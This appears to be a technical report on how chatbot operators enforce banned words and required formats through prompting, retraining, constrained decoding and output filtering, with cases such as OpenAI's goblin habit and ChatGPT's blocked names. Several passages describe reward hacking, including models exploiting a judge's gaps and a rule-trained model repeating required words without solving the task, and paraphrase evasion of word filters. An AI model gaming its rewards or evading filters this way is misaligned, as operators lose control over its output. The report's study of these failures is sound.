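A user can lead a model to use a forbidden word without telling it to, because the word might naturally come up in the answer to an innocent question that gives no sign of conflicting with a rule. In one case, the system prompt banned the word "example". The direct request told the model to say the word, and the indirect one asked what "e.g." means in English and requested "a couple examples". Across all types of rule, models complied with the system prompt in 85.8% of direct conflicts and 83.1% of indirect ones. The average difference is small,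 but compliance fell from 96.3% to 86.3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned on.

When McCauley and colleagues made the rule stricter by adding clauses that covered encoded text and told the model to ignore override attempts, average compliance on a matched set of 99 direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. GPT 5.4 rose from 98.4% to 100%. A third version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%, but a model could fail that test by wording its refusal differently, even if it followed the original rule.

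Models were, if anything, better at following rules that a program can't check. They kept to restrictions on topics and on what they may say about a brand in 93.8% of conflicts, the highest average of any category. Whether a rule concerns surface wording or meaning matters a great deal when a filter enforces it, but seems to matter much less when the model is instructed to follow it. This makes the system prompt more useful for rules about meaning than its simplicity suggests.

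Some models don't give the system prompt priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over words, formats and style. Some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and some favored neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its internal state showed which instruction it would follow. On four of the conflicts, directly shifting that internal state raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to only 53%. An operator who rents a model cannot make that kind of change.

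### Long conversations

All the figures so far come from single answers, but companion chatbots hold conversations that go on for hours. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that models follow rules less reliably as a conversation continues. It simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns". The simulated user stated a rule in the first message and then asked about other things.

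With a single rule, average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by up to 12%. Average compliance fell by 38% when the user gave three rules together at the start, and by 63% when the user introduced three rules one after another. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, compliance returned to its initial level and then declined faster than before.

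Another model judged these answers, and in a separate check it wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant answers. The absolute compliance levels are therefore uncertain. The decline is less affected, unless the judge wrongly rejects more answers as a conversation goes on.

The decline can begin much earlier than turn 50. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept 89% of its active rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Telling the model in the system prompt to list its current rules before each answer made the results worse, because its list matched the real one only 0.3% of the time.

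Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product over $50. At turn 17 it recommended headphones and gave their price, $349, in the same sentence.

An operator is in a somewhat better position than these users because its software can put the rule into every request and repeat it just before the latest message, whereas a user in *SEQUOR* states it only once. Repetition probably slows the decline. But the instruction that failed in *StateWise* was in a system prompt, so an operator should not assume that a reminder works until it has tested one in conversations as long as those its users have.

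### What the operator gets

An instruction cannot satisfy a law that requires an operator to "prevent" an output, as the early print of Washington's bill did. Even GPT 5.4's perfect score covers only 495 answers, five for each of 99 cases. A service that sends a million answers a day produces that many in under a minute, and its users can make requests that the test didn't cover.

If the duty is only to take "reasonable measures", an operator would find it hard to show it had met the duty without at least telling the model to avoid the word. An instruction takes almost no effort, applies to semantic rules as well as surface-level ones, and works most of the time with a good model. Whether it is enough by itself probably depends on the word and on what the operator knew. An operator who bans a high-pressure word with one line in a system prompt and never checks the results has ignored a predictable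 failure.

The operator can easily check whether a ban works by sampling answers to typical questions with and without it and counting how often the word appears. If the ban makes no difference, or makes the word more common, the operator should remove it from the prompt. If the word remains frequent, the operator needs something stronger. Rana recommends then filtering the finished text. *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses the word game Taboo to compare prompting with two deeper interventions.

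Moving a rule out of the prompt and into a program also takes a factor out of the product and, by Vasileva's average, makes the remaining rules slightly easier to follow. Rules about notices, formats and fixed phrases are the obvious ones to move, which leaves the prompt for rules about meaning.

Multiplying failure rates can also help the operator. If an instruction fails in 2% of answers and a separate checker misses 5% of those failures, only one answer in a thousand reaches the user with a breach. This again assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated, which may well be false for semantic rules. Sentences that break a rule despite the instruction are often subtle, such as a hint of affection with no forbidden word in it, and a checker is likely to miss them for the same reason.

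## Training a word out of a model: OpenAI's goblins and em dashes

OpenAI's instruction about goblins was a stopgap for a habit that the company's own training had created. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the habit. Retraining can make a word far rarer than an instruction can, but it takes time, has side effects, and still doesn't bring the violation rate to zero.

### How the goblins got in

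After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

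Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

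The prompt explained only part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. One of OpenAI's rewards was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it also unintentionally favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

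OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. This is not very surprising, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. OpenAI inferred from the parallel rise that the reward's effect had spread to answers without the prompt. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more strongly.

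The habit could also spread when a model's answers were reused as training data. Developers often use such answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the texts it is given. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and a model trained on them mentions goblins more often, including in answers that may become the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

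The effects of training can also spread in more harmful ways. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. A developer that trains a companion persona to tell adults "I missed you" therefore shouldn't assume that the children's version, which runs on the same weights, will be unaffected.

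### Three remedies and a delay

OpenAI first retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell without retraining, because most of them came from that option. The company then removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes could only help models it had not yet trained. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

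The third remedy, the stopgap, was an instruction that OpenAI added to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, when employees noticed the goblins there. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the line appeared twice. It forbade the model to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The exception makes this a semantic rule, because applying it requires judging whether a creature is relevant to the query.

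OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without the instructions against mentioning goblins, for users who wanted Codex to mention them. The command works because Codex keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer. Users can delete instructions stored this way, but not a trained habit, so an operator that relies on instructions has to prevent this.

When OpenAI published its account on April 29, 2026, more than five months after GPT-5.1 came out, its newest model still had the habit. Complying with a new law would probably be somewhat faster, because the developer would know from the start which word to target. OpenAI spent much of that time not knowing the cause, and at first not worrying about it. A developer responding to a law would still have to train, test and release the model, and any model already in training may come out with the old habit. New York's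 operators had about nine weeks between the law's signing and its start date, and those that rent a model have to wait for the developer to change it.

Training can be quick. Pyatkin and colleagues needed about a day on eight graphics processors to train each of their small models to follow surface-level rules. Wu and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced a model three days after launch because it kept repeating the same requests to outside software. Xiaomi kept the model's name, so operators got a different model without changing anything. An operator that had measured its violation rate on the first version would have had to measure it again.

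OpenAI's models do seem to have eventually stopped overusing the word "goblin". *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study of words and phrases that AI models overuse, dates the habit to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5.

### The em dash

The em dash (—) was harder to remove. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes despite strict standing instructions not to. When one user selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove its em dash, the revision contained another.

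On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would now obey users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, a settings field for standing preferences. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters* noted that a request in the chat itself might still fail. OpenAI made a more careful claim than Altman, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, that ChatGPT was "better" at avoiding the dash when told to. Gizmodo reported that users replied to Altman saying they were still getting dashes.

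A few months later, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how well such a ban worked. Freeburg had four models write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions, then without markdown (symbols for headings, bullet points and bold text), and then with the added sentence "Do not use em dashes". The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
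|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23, so GPT-4.1 used em dashes more often when told not to than those writers did with no rule. In 5,000-word essays, its rate under the ban was 6.97. GPT-5.4, released after Altman's announcement, used no em dashes in ten essays under the ban, though a sample that small could miss a rare failure.

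GPT-5.4 also used few em dashes when nobody had banned them, and later models use even fewer. Graphite's October update, *AI Tells* (2026), compared articles on nearly 10,000 topics and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used them 99% less often than Claude Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) gives the rates per 1,000 words as 2.92 for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, and notes that the prompt did not ask the models to avoid known habits.

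The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a similar drop in Claude Fable 5.2, as reported in 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026). The previous version averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply, and the new one averaged about one per 20 replies. The new version's replies were also 43% shorter, but that alone would have reduced the average only to about 3.6.

Neither measurement shows which change in training was responsible. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for well-known habits and try to remove them. Freeburg's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that later training can control such a habit. The version without that training produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the version with it produced none in 9,241, although the difference could easily be due to chance with counts this small.

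A rate of 0.015 per 1,000 words is one em dash in about 67,000 words. That would satisfy almost any reader, but a service that sends a million 300-word answers a day would still produce about 4,500 em dashes. If each were a separate violation, as each use of a medical title is under California's AB 489, the operator would break the law thousands of times a day.

Removing the dash also did little to change the style people associated with it. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers, only 4% fewer than in Opus 5. Some patterns became more common, including "can help you", which appeared eight times as often. In the Artificial Analysis comparison of the two versions, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of being judged the more natural writer.

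### Training for a rule on purpose

A developer can use the 1 or 0 from the checking function V directly as the reward, as *Instructions are all you need* (2025) does for rules that code can check. Pyatkin and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt and used a method called GRPO, which in its standard form compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

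Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers contain a banned word, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Aᵢ is then about +0.58 for each of the 12 compliant answers and −1.73 for each of the other 4.

With this method, Pyatkin and colleagues raised one small model's compliance with keyword rules from 79.3% to 95.4%. On 58 kinds of rule that were not in its training, its score rose only from 25.5 to 44.6. Leaving keyword rules out of the training lowered scores on the standard test more than leaving out rules about capital letters or format. A developer that needs a word ban should therefore train on word bans rather than rely on general training in following rules.

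The training made the same model's answers worse, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In the most extreme example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required the answer to include certain words, such as "interview" and "shoulder". The trained model kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem. A model could satisfy a ban on certain words even more easily, by giving an empty answer.

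Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a second score for how well the answer fulfilled the request. The AlpacaEval result recovered to 31.6, but the score on unfamiliar rules fell to 30, losing most of its earlier gain.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used a more targeted method to train out lists of 1,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases. The method stops a story just before a banned word, for example after "Once upon a time, Princess", where the model would have written "Elara". It then trains the model to prefer several alternatives, such as "Nadia" or "Freya", while keeping the scores of all other tokens close to their old values. The table compares this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected text.

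| Method and model | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality before | Writing quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Gemma 3 12B | 83–92% | 67.8 | 67.3–68.9 |
| DPO, Gemma 3 12B | 81–82% | 67.8 | 54.6–63.0 |
| Targeted, Mistral Small | 89% | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Targeted, Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64.3 | 63.2 |

DPO also reduced the variety of Gemma's vocabulary to between 74% and 92% of its original level. The Llama result is weaker because Paech and colleagues trained only that model's final layer, as it was prone to repetition and other damage. Even the best result left about 8% of the banned phrases in place, while blocking the same phrases during generation removed all of them.

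For semantic rules, the reward has to come from a judge, usually another language model. *VerIF* (2025), for example, uses a language model to judge these rules and code only to check length, format and keywords. A model trained against such a judge can learn to exploit what the judge misses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that one method of this kind raised a story-writing model's repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6, and that some trained models inserted stray foreign tokens into their stories. Its own method lowered the score to 7.5, so the damage is avoidable. But if a judge misses subtle hints of affection, training against it may teach a companion chatbot to express affection that way.

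### Why a trained habit is no guarantee

Training never sets a word's probability to exactly zero, and it becomes less effective before the breaches stop. Under GRPO's formula, when all 16 answers in a group comply, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If a model breaks the rule once in 1,000 answers, about 98% of its groups contain no breach. A developer can look for prompts that cause more breaches, but users will always write some that the developer did not think of.

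Paech and colleagues wanted their models to use a banned phrase when a user explicitly asked for it. This exception makes sense for an overused word, since someone may want an essay about tapestries. If the law banned the word, the exception would let any user cause a breach by asking for it.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken or reverse earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to use the words in its examples. An operator that fine-tunes a compliant model on its own old chat logs may therefore bring back the "I" that the developer had trained out, much as reused answers helped spread OpenAI's goblins. With an open-weight model, anyone can deliberately bring the word back this way.

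## Blocking words and forcing formats while the text is generated

Unlike training, constrained decoding can make a forbidden word impossible, because the software that runs the model discards forbidden tokens before picking the next one. The same technique can force an answer to follow a fixed format or include a required sentence. But it blocks only specific strings, so the model can still express the same meaning in other words.

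### One step at a time

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives a general recipe that works with any language model. The software repeats three steps for every token:

1. A checker looks at the text so far and marks each token in the vocabulary as permitted or forbidden.
2. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again, and samples one of them.
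3. The checker reads the chosen token and updates its record of the text.

If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is permitted, and 0 if it is not

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose that after "Ask your" a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.9 and "nurse" 0.1. With "doctor" blocked, Z is 0.1 and the probability of "nurse" rises to 1.

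The simplest checker is a fixed token ban, a list of tokens that are forbidden throughout the answer. Banning the single token "doctor" doesn't stop the model from writing the word as "doc" followed by "tor". The two versions look the same to a reader but are different inputs to the model (*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, 2024).

Blocking the pieces of a banned word as well also prevents the model from writing harmless words. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that the model starts with that piece.

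A better checker tracks characters with an automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. For "doctor", the state can be how many of the word's first letters the text currently ends with. The checker forbids any token that would bring this number to six. After "doc" the state is three, so the checker forbids "tor" but permits "ument". After "fac" the state is zero, so it permits "tor".

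The table compares three ways of banning "doctor". The two character-level checkers ignore capitals.

| Text | Fixed ban on one token | Ban on the six letters in a row | Ban on the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, as a single token | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| doctor, as "doc" and "tor" | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Doctor | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| doctoral | Depends on how the model splits it | Blocks | Permits |
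| Dr. | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| médico (Spanish) | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The whole-word ban can force the model to write the wrong word, although it looks like the best of the three. The checker has to allow the letters "doctor" because the word might turn out to be "doctoral". Once the model has written "Ask your doctor", the checker blocks a space, a period or the end of the answer, since any of these would complete the banned word. The model can then only add more letters, and the user may read "Ask your doctorate".

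### What the guarantee covers

If the checker correctly implements a list B of forbidden strings, then

P(output contains b) = 0 for every string b in B

This holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks.

Blocking the strings in B guarantees nothing about other strings. A chatbot that cannot write "doctor" can still call itself a physician, and adding more titles to the list would not stop it from claiming twenty years of experience with patients.

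The guarantee also applies only to the characters the model generates, which may differ from what the user sees. In markdown, two asterisks on each side make text bold, so a checker that blocks the string "doctor" would allow "doc\*\*tor\*\*", which appears on the screen as "doctor" with its second half in bold. The checker has to account for how the text is displayed, or the operator has to turn such formatting off.

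An operator that rents its model may not be able to install a checker. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested four rented models. The models from Anthropic and xAI offered constrained decoding only for JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read. OpenAI's also accepted other grammars, which are formal descriptions of the permitted text.

### Going back to remove a word

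Backtracking avoids the "doctorate" problem by letting the model finish a word before checking it. If the finished word or phrase is on the banned list, the software returns to the start of that word or phrase, makes its first token less likely and generates again from there. This way, the list can ban "catatonic" and still allow "cat".

In Paech and colleagues' tests, backtracking removed every overused phrase from the stories, and the writing scored slightly higher than without a ban. The fixed token ban was unusable at 2,000 entries. At 8,000, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, with severe repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. A list of legally banned words would usually be much shorter, and a fixed ban on a few rare tokens probably does little harm.

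Backtracking gives a guarantee only if it is set to block completely. In Paech and colleagues' version, the first token's probability becomes

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.1, the probability of "doctor" after "Ask your" falls from 0.9 to 0.09. "Nurse" still has 0.1, so the software picks "doctor" again 47% of the time, and then lets it stand to avoid going round in circles. The leniency is deliberate, but an operator under a legal ban would need s = 1.

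The method is also slow. Frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. And an app that shows words as the model produces them has to hold some back, because it can't withdraw a word the user has already read.

### Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess, without using the forbidden words on the card. *Don't Say It!* used 194 Italian cards to test two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. It tested gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each description could be up to 30 words long, and using a word with the same root as a forbidden word also counted as a breach.

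Besides prompting, a fixed token ban and backtracking, the experiment tried **steering**, which changes the model's internal state during generation. For each forbidden word, the software found the internal feature that was most active when the model processed that word, then shifted the state away from those features. The table gives the share of valid descriptions, meaning those that contain no forbidden words, no related words and no mention of the target itself.

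| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed token ban | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

The fixed ban let through no forbidden or related words. Its failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the list. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 17.5% of descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% under prompting. With the related words blocked, the target was probably often the best word left. An operator could fix this in the game by adding the target to the list, but adding a single word would not be enough to enforce a law against implying something.

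Backtracking should have matched the fixed ban's violation rate of zero. It did for Gemma, but with reasoning turned on, 1.0% of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions contained a forbidden word and another 0.5% contained a related one. Checking every finished word against the list would have caught these, so the checker probably had a gap.

The fixed ban achieved its perfect record by blocking far too much. One card banned the phrase "per la miseria", a mild exclamation. The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words and blocked all 2,171 tokens that began with either. This also blocked the word "larghezza" ("width").

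Eight people then tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions. They succeeded with 38.1% of the descriptions written under blocking, 31.0% under steering and 23.4% under prompting. Blocking and prompting each had only about 60 guesses, so the difference between them could be due to chance, and some blocked descriptions may have revealed the target. But there is no sign that blocking words stopped the descriptions from conveying the idea. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the target was also among its ten most likely answers more often under either kind of blocking (17%) than under prompting (11%), though less often than with no rule (25%).

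Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked four small models to label movie reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, leaving ten alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 82–95% to 76–86%, so the models still expressed the right judgment about most reviews.

Players win at Taboo by conveying an idea without its usual words, but if a law is meant to suppress the idea itself, doing this is paraphrase evasion. Some models also switched languages. Among the descriptions that people read, about 6% of those generated with words blocked and 45% of those generated with steering had drifted out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish.

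### Required formats

Constrained decoding suits rules about what an answer must contain better than rules about what it must not convey. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values they may take, so an operator could require a "notice" field containing one fixed sentence. The checker then allows only that sentence in the field, and the operator's app can display it above the answer.

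How well this works depends on the engine, the software that turns the schema into a checker. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected almost 10,000 real schemas for *JSONSchemaBench* and tested six engines. The table shows four of their results. In each cell, the first number is the share of schemas the engine accepted, and the second is the share for which it produced a valid answer.

| System | Function calls | Medium schemas (30–100 fields) | Hard schemas (100–500 fields) |
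|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no constraint | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the complicated schemas but delivered a valid answer for nearly all of those it accepted. (It ran on OpenAI's own model, while the other three rows used a very small Llama model.) For a legal duty, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and failing to enforce it, because the operator learns of the problem before any user does. XGrammar often accepted schemas without fully enforcing them. In a separate test suite covering 45 features of the schema language, it permitted some invalid output for 38 of them, while Guidance did so for one. A format with two fields, a notice and an answer, is much simpler than most of these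 schemas, but an operator should still test that its engine enforces the format it accepts.

Newer models often produce valid formats without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a median compliance of 97.5% across 21 models, and 99.97% for GPT-5.4. Weaker models benefit much more from enforcement, which raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% across the six open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found that the most frequent error without enforcement was wrapping the JSON in markdown code marks. Removing the marks fixed only 48% of those answers, because the rest had other errors.

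An enforced format can still come out broken if the answer is too long. Operators limit the number of tokens per answer, and the software stops generating at that limit, even in the middle of a field. *templar* (2026), which used models to write templates for radiology reports, found that 28.1% of 409 outputs from locally run models failed a strict format check, mostly because they were cut off. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) describes a checker that prevents this. At each step, it estimates the fewest tokens needed to finish the format and blocks any token that would leave too little room.

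Truncating a long answer can cut off a notice at the end, so an operator should put a required notice at the beginning. Truncation hardly matters for a banned string, because if the full answer doesn't contain the letters "doctor", no shortened version does either.

A valid format is also weak evidence that the content is correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. With the schema enforced, every answer from Gemma 2 2B was valid, but only 2.0% of the orders were right. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B also gave only valid answers, and 81.3% of its orders were right. Similarly, a chatbot can fill in the "notice" field correctly and then write in the "answer" field that it is human.

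### Effects on the rest of the answer

Blocking one token at a time changes the odds among the permitted answers. Suppose a model begins its advice with "Ask your" or "Get some", each with probability 0.5. It continues "Ask your" with "doctor" with probability 0.9 or "nurse" with probability 0.1, and always continues "Get some" with "rest". The table compares blocking "doctor" token by token with generating whole answers and discarding those that contain it.

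| Answer | No ban | Discarding whole answers | Blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask your doctor | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask your nurse | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Get some rest | 50% | 91% | 50% |

Discarding whole answers leaves the model ten times as likely to recommend rest as the nurse. Token-by-token blocking makes the two equally likely, because the software intervenes only after the model has written "Ask your". *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with the word "malaria". To avoid the word naturally, a model would have to stop writing the sentences about mosquitoes that lead up to it, but blocking only the word leaves those sentences as likely as before.

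Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, describe a case where blocking raises the probability of one string from 1/17 to 1/2. They also trained a small program to estimate, before each choice, how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On a set of formal grammars, using these estimates brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the ideal on average, by a standard measure, and took at most 25% longer than plain blocking. They tested the method on formulas and database queries, so it may work less well for blocking a banned word in conversation.

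Whether blocking makes answers worse is a separate question. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it cannot make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the rule permits that answer. The probability of a permitted answer y becomes

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. No Z is greater than 1, so q(y) is never smaller than p(y). This is compatible with the distortion in the table. "Ask your nurse" rises from 5% to 50% and "Get some rest" stays at 50%, so neither becomes less likely, but only one of them gains.

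In most experiments, blocking did little harm when it only enforced a format. On three reasoning tasks, Geng and colleagues found that constrained answers were as accurate as unconstrained ones or more accurate by up to about four percentage points. Lee and colleagues found losses in open-weight models, but most came from asking for a format in the prompt, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Blocking lowered them by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the loss.

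The one large exception was GPT-5.4 nano. It answered 88.9% of a set of math problems correctly in free text, but its score dropped by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another structured format. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with JSON, which its training had probably covered much better. An operator therefore has to test the particular model and format it plans to use.

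For banned words, the proof's last condition is often the one that fails. If a user describes chest pain, the best answer may be "Call your doctor now", and a block on "doctor" reduces its probability to zero. The model may produce a good substitute, such as "Call an ambulance", but the method doesn't ensure this. An operator can check by giving the model the same questions with and without the block and having someone qualified compare the answers.

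## Filtering finished text: the names ChatGPT would not print

An operator that rents its model often can't block tokens during generation, but it can search the text before showing it to the user. OpenAI did something like this in ChatGPT, apparently to prevent false statements about particular people. In late 2024, users discovered six personal names that made the chatbot stop with an error message. The filter blocked the names consistently, but it also blocked true statements about those people and about others who shared their names.

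### Six names

David Mayer was the name that drew attention. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when users asked who Mayer was, ChatGPT started to answer, then erased the text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response."

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended it. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so OpenAI was evidently searching the model's output as well as the user's input. Users also found that ChatGPT stopped at the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, David Faber, a CNBC anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

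Hood's name was probably the first on the list. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there but, according to his lawyers, had reported the bribes. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT was failing on his name. Ars Technica tentatively dates the first filter on a person's name to that agreement.

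Some reports describe a lawsuit, but Gizmodo quotes Hood as saying, "I did not launch court action." *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports that his lawyer confirmed OpenAI had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Wilding (2024) noted in February 2024 that ChatGPT no longer produced the false claim with its newer model, GPT-4. The model may have improved, or the filter may only have stopped every answer about Hood.

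OpenAI confirmed much less than this. It said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and kept the name out of responses. It told The New York Times that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). It did not comment on individual cases, saying only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy".

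Complaints may explain why OpenAI blocked the other names, but this is an inference, and it fits some names better than others. Turley had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented. Scorza had explained publicly how to use European data protection law to make OpenAI delete personal data. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody seems to know why Faber was on the list. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT printed it.

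Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was speculating when it claimed to know the cause. The Ars Technica reporter replied that OpenAI had not disputed the account. This is weak support, since the company wasn't discussing individual cases.

OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer" by December 3, 2024, but left the other five in place. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and still got the error. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since removed the remaining blocks.

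### Searching text as it arrives

ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still generating it, which slightly complicates even a simple search. The software first has to normalize the text by putting all letters in lower case, removing formatting marks and invisible characters, and turning line breaks into ordinary spaces. "DAVID MAYER" and "David \*\*Mayer\*\*" then both become "david mayer".

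Next, the software compares the text with its list. If it searched each piece separately, it would miss a name that arrived as "David Ma" and "yer", so it has to keep track of how much of a listed name has already arrived. It should also match whole words only. Otherwise "Cambrian hoodie" would set off the filter, because it contains "brian hood".

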